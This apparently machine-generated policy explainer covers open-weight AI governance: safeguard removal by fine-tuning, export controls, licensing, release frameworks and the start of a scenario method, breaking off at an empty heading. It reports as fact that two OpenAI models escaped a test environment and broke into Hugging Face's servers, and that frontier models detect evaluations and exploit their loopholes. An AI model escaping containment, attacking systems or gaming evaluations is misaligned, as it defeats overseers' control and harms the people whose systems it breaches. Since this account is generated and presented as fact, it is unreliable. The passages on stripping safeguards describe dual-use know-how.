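# Governing Open-Weight AI Models: Scenarios, Monitoring, Incident Response and Public Communication

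## What open-weight models are and what changes when weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights (its trained parameters), so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chatbot or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen models and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight.

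The difference between open-weight and closed models matters to governments because most established ways of limiting harm from an AI model depend on the developer's servers, and a downloaded copy runs without them. The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December 2026, by one composite index.

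The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on open-weight models. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. It makes no policy recommendations. The chapter describes a tradeoff that arises from access to the weights. The same access that lets a university adapt a model to a neglected language also lets a criminal remove its safeguards, which are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans.

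### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them many times to calculate a probability for every possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start at random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast amount of text, to improve the predictions. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and the code that runs them is short by comparison.

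Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.1 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, but running the model takes a server full of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Someone supplies examples of the behaviour they want, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights again. This costs far less than building a leading model from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can teach a model to draft contracts or take medical notes. It can also erase the refusals that the developer trained in, because they depend on the same weights. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service but keep the weights themselves.

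### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

Open-source software comes with what people need to rebuild it and a licence to use it for any purpose, but most open-weight developers withhold the training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required account of the training data. Fully open models do exist. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

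Licences differ too. Amazon lets people modify Ergo and redistribute it in commercial products only if they comply with its acceptable-use policy, whereas the open-source definition forbids licences from discriminating between fields of use. Restrictions on use are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

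The lack of training data is the biggest obstacle for scientists who want to reproduce an open-weight model. Policy debates focus on the weights because they are enough for someone to repurpose the model, for good or harmful ends.

### Which controls end

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems. The table lists the controls this makes possible and what happens to each one on a downloaded copy.

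| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor use | Developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse | Developer sees nothing |
| Filter | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can leave the filters out |
| Ban users | Developer closes the account | No account exists |
| Patch | One fix reaches every user | Each operator decides whether to install the new version |
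| Withdraw | Developer switches the model off | Developer can take down its own download page, and existing copies keep working |

Anthropic used the last of these controls on 12 June 2026. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that it cut off all users, not only foreign ones. Fable 5 had gone on wide release that week. Moonshot AI could not now cut off all users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even under a government order, because the model's weights have been published.

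Amazon loses control only over the downloaded copies. It also sells access to Ergo through its own cloud service, where it can still monitor, filter and ban. Any other hosting platform (a service that stores weights for download or runs models for customers) can do the same. But a user who dislikes those controls can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

Changes a developer makes to a model before publication carry over to the published weights. For example, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that research by the institute and its partners found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information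 at run time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai.

A developer can also choose staged release, widening access in steps with a decision at each one. Z.ai did this with its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered it through a monitored service, and finally it published the weights.

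Closed models also carry risks. People misuse hosted chatbots and get around their filters, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards through developers' own fine-tuning services. Thieves could also take closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Developers' control over closed models is therefore imperfect, but they have almost no control over a model once its weights are published.

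### What people gain from open weights

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open models. Staff first sent the attack logs to leading closed models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Staff then analyzed the logs on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this also kept the attacker data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

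*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) observes that the story suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on hosting open models. The story is still hard to dismiss, because the intruders turned out to be two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. In this case, a closed developer's models carried out the attack and the defence relied on open weights.

That is private hosting, and a hospital or ministry whose records must not leave the building has the same reason to want it. Independence from a supplier is a related benefit. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in an afternoon because of a dispute they had no part in, and foreign customers learned that another country's government could cause such a loss. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad, but the owner of a copy still relies on someone else for the next version.

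Some research is impossible without a model's weights. Interpretability researchers need them to study the computations inside a model, because an API returns little besides answers. Auditors need them too if they want to know how dangerous a model becomes after fine-tuning. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about the model.

Local adaptation is the benefit with the most examples. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that AI Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the Chinese screen maker BOE built one for its factories on domestic open models. People's Daily is Chinese state media and an advocate of open models. Mozilla, also an advocate, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, using a model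 small enough to run on the phone.

Publishing weights also makes hosts compete on price, because any company can host the model. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in one web-page design test. GLM-5.2 was listed at $4.40 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. A single test is weak evidence of general quality, but a price gap this large puts pressure on closed developers wherever the open model is good enough.

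Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing or infrastructure as a challenge, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

### What can go wrong

**Removable safeguards.** The UK AI Security Institute reports that current methods for making a model resist tampering fail after minutes of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. An attacker can get these examples from the model itself by prompting it in the right way. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter frontier model takes money and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But one such actor is enough to strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues describe how well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards through ordinary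 fine-tuning on harmless data, without standard tests detecting the change.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how downloaded copies are used, so it cannot detect abuse or trace it to a person. This also weakens the evidence on which policy depends. If few cases of serious misuse of open-weight models are on record, there may have been few, or nobody may have been in a position to see them. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate.

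The spread of published weights cannot be reversed. GLM-5.3 had 410,100 downloads within a month of its release on 4 September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Many of those will be automated or repeated, but a few surviving copies are enough to keep a model in circulation. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which deters casual users and slows the spread, but does not stop a determined person who has a copy or knows someone who does.

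A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights once they are published, which gives a cautious decision maker a reason to wait. However, waiting delays the benefits, and it adds little safety if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

**Inherited flaws.** A downstream variant is a modified copy of a model that someone other than the developer makes or shares. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen alone has more than 170,000 of them. They descend from many versions of Qwen, so no single flaw reaches them all, but a weakness in a popular version passes to whatever people build on it, and fixing that version does not automatically fix the variants. Attackers can also study an open model for as long as they like to find tricks that work on similar closed models.

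### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. A list of dangers is not enough to decide whether a particular release is a bad idea, because some of the danger exists already.

Suppose that fraudsters using the tools now on the market cheat 1,000 people a month in some country. A developer publishes a new open-weight model and the figure rises to 1,020. The marginal risk of the release is 20 victims a month. The other 1,000 would have lost their money anyway. (If banks use the same model to catch fraud, the figure could fall, and the marginal risk would be negative.)

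If ten releases in a row each add 2%, the monthly figure rises from 1,000 to about 1,219, even though each release looks like a minor change from the one before. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time as well as each release.

The harder problem is deciding what baseline to compare an open model with. Suppose a closed model can already find flaws in hospital software, and a developer is about to publish an open model that does it equally well. A supporter of release will say that the capability is already available. A critic will answer that the closed developer refuses such requests and bans people who persist, so the release would make the capability available without those safeguards. Both have a point, and who is closer to the truth depends on how well the closed model's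 safeguards work against the attackers in question. Evaluators could measure this, but Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

### Who publishes the leading models

On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models at the end of 2026, and Ergo leads the American ones. The table also includes other developers from the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo on 1 December, and two Chinese developers whose models are among the most popular on Hugging Face.

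| Developer | Home | Recent open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Beijing | GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen3.8-27B |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | V4-Pro |
| Amazon | Seattle | Ergo |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Muse Spark Open |
| Nvidia | Santa Clara, California | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Thinking Machines Lab | San Francisco | Inkling 2 Small |
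| Mistral | Paris | Large 4 |

Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August, more than any other country's, Stan reports. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer survey. A government outside China therefore has no direct authority over the developers of many of the models its citizens use.

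The same survey found that, among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. A rule for open models in general would therefore apply mostly to small systems that raise little concern.

Governments therefore have three tasks. Because nobody can take back a release, officials have to do most of their thinking beforehand, while the future is still unclear, so they have to compare how each policy would fare in several possible futures. Because the developer can no longer see how its model is used, somebody else has to build the capacity to monitor what happens and respond. Officials also have to explain their choices to people with very different interests at stake, such as a clinic that wants to keep its records in-house and a hospital whose software an attacker is probing.

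## What governments and developers do now, and what they disagree about

The United States, China and the European Union all allow developers to publish the weights of capable models, but all three have rules or draft rules that affect which models developers release and on what terms. A scenario for open models has to start from these policies and the dispute over what should replace them.

### The United States

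The US government's best-known intervention of 2026 was an export control. In an order of 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

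Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and says it showed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

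The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It also describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

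American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from this review. Outsiders cannot easily check how far the exemption goes, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). An article in Tech Policy Press argues against any such exemption. It says a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as developers of closed models should. An exemption would also mean less scrutiny for the models that nobody can patch or withdraw later.

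Chinese open models have had a worse reception. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), unsettled Silicon Valley. Some officials alleged that Chinese developers had copied American closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tech Policy Press reports that these officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation. By September, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the options included sanctions, and liability for companies that host Chinese models. A general ban was still hypothetical on 4 November, when *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asked what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

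### China

China's government has long supported open models, and its policy documents still put growth first. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls the promotion of AI innovation the top priority, alongside the prevention of safety risks. (TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.)

By late July 2026, however, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the options went as far as barring public release.

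On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives other open-source exports a simplified licence. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

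This is nearly the reverse of the American directive, which cut off access to hosted models but did not affect published weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its support for open weights. Beijing gives up little by exempting public technology, since it could not recall those models anyway. The draft matters more for future models, because officials can refuse even a simplified licence. Companies abroad that build on Qwen or GLM cannot yet know how often officials will do so.

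The Framework 3.0 came out on 14 September, a month before the draft. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it under the guidance of China's internet regulator and kept the structure of the 2024 and 2025 versions, which classify risks and set out technical responses and governance measures. For open models, according to Tse and colleagues, TC260 asks model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) had already found growing concern in Chinese standards work about the abuse of open-source models.

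The framework is guidance and is not binding on its own. Interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (华侨网, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. A Chinese developer that ignores it therefore takes some risk, even though the text sets no penalty.

### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from supplying the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A licence that restricts use may not qualify, so an open-weight model with an acceptable-use policy, such as Ergo, could fall outside the exemption.

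The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when the computation used in training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

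which is just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count.)

Above the limit, an open developer must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents, as a closed developer must. Tse and colleagues add that someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rule applies to a company that adapts a model and sells the result, but an anonymous uploader is likely to ignore it.

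Lawmakers like to use computation because it is easy to count before release, but it is only a rough measure of danger. Distillation makes it even less reliable, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's outputs needs less computation to reach the same capability. The Act lets the European Commission designate models below the limit as posing systemic risk, but someone must first notice that a small model is dangerous.

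### What each lever can reach

Governments and developers have five main levers over open models.

| Lever | Who uses it | Where it acts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release rules | Governments | Before publication, on developers under their law | Developers elsewhere, and models already published |
| Export controls | Governments | Chips, hosted services and unpublished weights | Weights anyone can download, and misuse at home |
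| Duties on hosting platforms | Governments, or platforms by choice | Download pages and hosted copies | Private copies and direct sharing |
| Staged release | Developers, or governments as a condition | The period before publication | Use after publication |
| Public funding | Governments | Which models and defences get built | Developers with their own money |

Export controls require sellers to know who their buyers are, which isn't possible when anyone can download a model. An analysis in Just Security makes this argument against controls on open models. It adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wants the weights, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. US export law has generally exempted technology that is already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered some closed weights but excluded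 published ones, and the Trump administration later dropped the rule.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on remote access, in which Chinese companies use restricted chips over the internet without importing them. Such rules can slow the training of future models but cannot affect existing ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs, and turning to the firms that provide access to models.

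Most people encounter open models on hosting platforms. Tse and colleagues describe identity checks and usage monitoring by platforms and other downstream deployers as the main controls left once the developer can no longer restrict access. The largest models need a server full of chips, so most users rent access from a host. A requirement for hosts to check and monitor users would cover them, but it would have far less effect on small models that run on a laptop. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's use restrictions often fail to carry over to modified versions that people upload to platforms.

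**Public funding** gets less attention than restriction, although many governments already use it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by a co-author of an index of national AI projects, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 50 that are language models, 40 disclose how they were built, and 23 of those 40 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. If developers stopped publishing strong weights, these governments would have to pay for much more training themselves.

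Some authors want to use funding to change which countries lead in open-weight AI. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that if Europe uncritically replaced American closed models with Chinese open ones, it would only swap one dependency for another. Funding can give users a safer model to choose, although it cannot stop a dangerous release.

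### Whether weights are speech

A US rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would probably be challenged in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

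Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

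Model weights are harder to classify as protected speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. On this view, weights are more like a machine than a text. A defender of release can answer that researchers publish weights to share their results, and that other researchers study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

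Film censorship law offers a precedent for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and submit to prompt review by a judge. A licensing office for weights could work under the same conditions, but officials would need to test each model and have their evidence ready within days or weeks of seeing it.

### The case for free release

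The best-known statement of the case for open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and the list later passed 200, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. OpenAI also signed, although two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

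The letter concedes that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt. In its view, restricting open models would deprive law-abiding defenders of access without stopping attackers. The letter adds that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many more people look for flaws.

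Three days later, a large group of companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared defensive tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the Hugging Face break-in as its main example, because Hugging Face's staff relied on an open model to review more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The alliance asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and evaluation tools. The letter similarly calls for computing power for startups and researchers, and opposes "premature restrictions".

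Another argument for open weights is economic. They let a school or a factory use a cheap specialised model where it does not need the best one, and keep control of its data and of what it builds. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that free models discourage investment in better ones, a concern separate from misuse. Truth on the Market rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

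The security argument for open release is strongest when a similar open model is already available, because releasing another adds little risk. It is weakest for the first open model to reach a new capability, because attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, without a closed provider's filters.

Both camps have money at stake. Axios points out that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many signatories of the letter host open models or build products on them.

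### The case for restriction above a capability threshold

A capability threshold would leave most open models alone and stop or delay the release of those that could do severe damage. Since models with over 100 billion weights account for about 1% of Hugging Face downloads, a high threshold would affect very few of the models people use.

The argument for restriction starts from the fact that a government cannot undo a release, but can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. People can also remove a released model's safeguards, so regulators have to consider what it could do for an attacker without them. Some models already have worrying capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines'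 *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites this report and asks whether society would be safer if everyone had such skills.

The main practical weakness of a threshold is that it depends on a reliable test. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous model may therefore pass, and a harmless one may fail if regulators count what it can do in a laboratory but ignore how hard that would be in the real world. A national threshold also leaves foreign developers free to publish, and once they do, a domestic ban on the same capability mostly burdens domestic users.

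Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as a middle path, with investment in technical safeguards and society's preparedness. A 2024 US review found too little evidence for restrictions, which might suggest that a government could also wait for a first serious incident before restricting anything. However, the weights involved would already be in circulation by then.

### Anthropic's stated position

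Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 27 July 2026 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government, especially China's, builds models more powerful than America's and uses them for military superiority or repression. This worry applies whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second worry is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models from any country may carry more of this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because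 attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. To be effective this would have to be global, and include China.

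Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that the question should be settled by testing.

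The July post does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails a mandatory test. A closed developer could add filters and monitoring and try again. An open developer would have to change the model itself or withhold the weights, so failing could have much heavier consequences for open models. If failure meant the weights could not be published, mandatory testing would work as a capability threshold, though not as a ban on open models as a category.

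The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the rest of the programme inconsistent. AI companies have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, so they need to explain more fully why they object to others training on their outputs. The firm also notes that Anthropic sells to US government and defence customers, so the China argument is about which state has the capability. That may be good American policy, but it is not a safety argument.

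### The case for staged release

Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models and is a founding partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance, but it thinks releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. The lab wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to use what they learn from each step to guide the next.

In the early-access step, trusted defenders can find weaknesses and patch systems before others have the model. Fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers lets them build detection tools. Vetted safety researchers can study the model's internals, the kind of research that revealed how shallow refusals are. Monitored public access then lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to respond. The lab does not promise to release the weights afterwards, and it expects some models to become safer to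 release as defences improve.

For example, the lab gathered three kinds of evidence on its own model, Inkling. It ran internal tests on dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages. It gave early access to four outside organisations, which tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and cyber capabilities, and attempts by the model to deceive or escape control. Finally, it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dangerous-capability tests. These versions did about as well as existing open models, so the lab concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

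That method is sound for a model behind the frontier, but it gives less guidance for the leading open model, which has no equal among open models to serve as a baseline. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next stage, what should pause a release or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

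Z.ai moved GLM-5.3 through similar stages quickly. Its release statement, dated 14 August 2026, cited dual-use risks, and the weights came out three weeks later. A security company can learn a lot about a model in that time, but a hospital that updates its software twice a year cannot do much with the findings. Staged release helps only to the extent that defenders use the time it gives them, and competition pushes developers to keep that time short.

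### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues is an attempt to turn these choices into a procedure for developers. It applies to open-weight models at or near the frontier in areas that matter for risk. The developer judges four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model and under what oversight. For published weights this could be anywhere, with none.
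- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a developer's own. Since one team can repost a stripped model for everyone else, the developer cannot consider each group alone.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible for an attacker. The developer has to measure this after hostile fine-tuning, since the published version is only the starting point.
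- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand harm and recover from it, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could be too dangerous to publish in March and acceptable in October if defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit by then. A closed model can be more capable than an open one before it crosses the threshold, because monitoring and account bans absorb some of the risk.

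The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
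| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in an area such as cyber offence or biological threats | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

How much testing an open-weight model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks.

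The yellow zone applies only until a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can keep a model in that zone while it controls access, but must be satisfied that the risk is green before it releases the weights. If a published model later turns out to be red, only hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders can respond.

The framework relies on holistic judgement and sets no numerical thresholds between zones. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the more convenient one. Resilience also varies greatly between countries, but a published model reaches all of them at once. Developers currently decide which country's resilience to use as the standard. Choosing a well-defended country would expose less resilient ones, while choosing the least resilient might mean never publishing at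 all.

### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about open weights often want the same things, such as safe hospitals and access to useful technology, but they differ on factual questions that nobody has settled yet.

The biggest disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter says it does, Amodei doubts it, and Thinking Machines calls the net effect uncertain. The answer may well differ by field. A software company can write a patch in days, although many of its customers will install it late. Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about open models if some are thinking of cyberattacks and others of pandemics.

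R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Anthropic made a similar point about its own model in June, when it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The value of a restriction depends largely on how soon an equivalent model appears without safeguards. Delaying attackers by two weeks is hardly worth the drawbacks, but a year would let many organisations repair their systems.

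Researchers also disagree about whether a developer can remove dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. Thinking Machines suspects that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. It accepts that a capable model might work out the missing parts. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, and Tse and colleagues describe methods that keep some capabilities in separate modules, which the developer can withhold. So far these methods have worked only at small scale. If they worked on the largest models, developers could safely publish far more of those models. Separating dangerous knowledge from the rest is probably harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

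Supporters and critics of open models make different assumptions about how secure closed models are. Those who favor restricting open models assume that closed developers keep attackers out reasonably well. Mishcon de Reya observes that the most instructive event of the summer, the escape of OpenAI's models during a test, did not involve open weights. But one failure does not show how often closed models' safeguards succeed, and closed developers hold most of the data needed to find out.

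How American restrictions would affect China is just as uncertain. Brookings and Hedlin expect users to turn to Chinese models if American open ones fall behind. That assumes China keeps publishing its models, and the October draft gives Beijing a way to stop their release. Amodei believes chip controls can hold Chinese developers back because China makes few advanced chips. Truth on the Market argues that export controls don't achieve their aims. If Amodei is right, chip controls could give defenders more time to prepare for strong open models. If not, governments will have to prepare sooner, whatever they decide about their own developers.

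## How to build a set of scenarios

A scenario is a consistent description of a possible future, used to test decisions rather than to make predictions. An official deciding on open-weight models needs several, because a release rule that makes sense if open models stay a year behind closed ones may be useless if they catch up in a month.

Building a set of scenarios takes eight steps: specifying the decision and the time horizon, listing the drivers (the uncertain factors that distinguish one scenario from another), choosing a few of them, combining them, removing the combinations that make no sense, writing up the rest as stories, having outsiders challenge the stories, and setting a date for revision.

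The main example here is a set of general AI scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank mentioned earlier, worked on from August 2024 to April 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the scenarios, and the centre explains its method separately, in enough detail for outsiders to check it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a useful comparison.

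### Fix the decision and the time horizon

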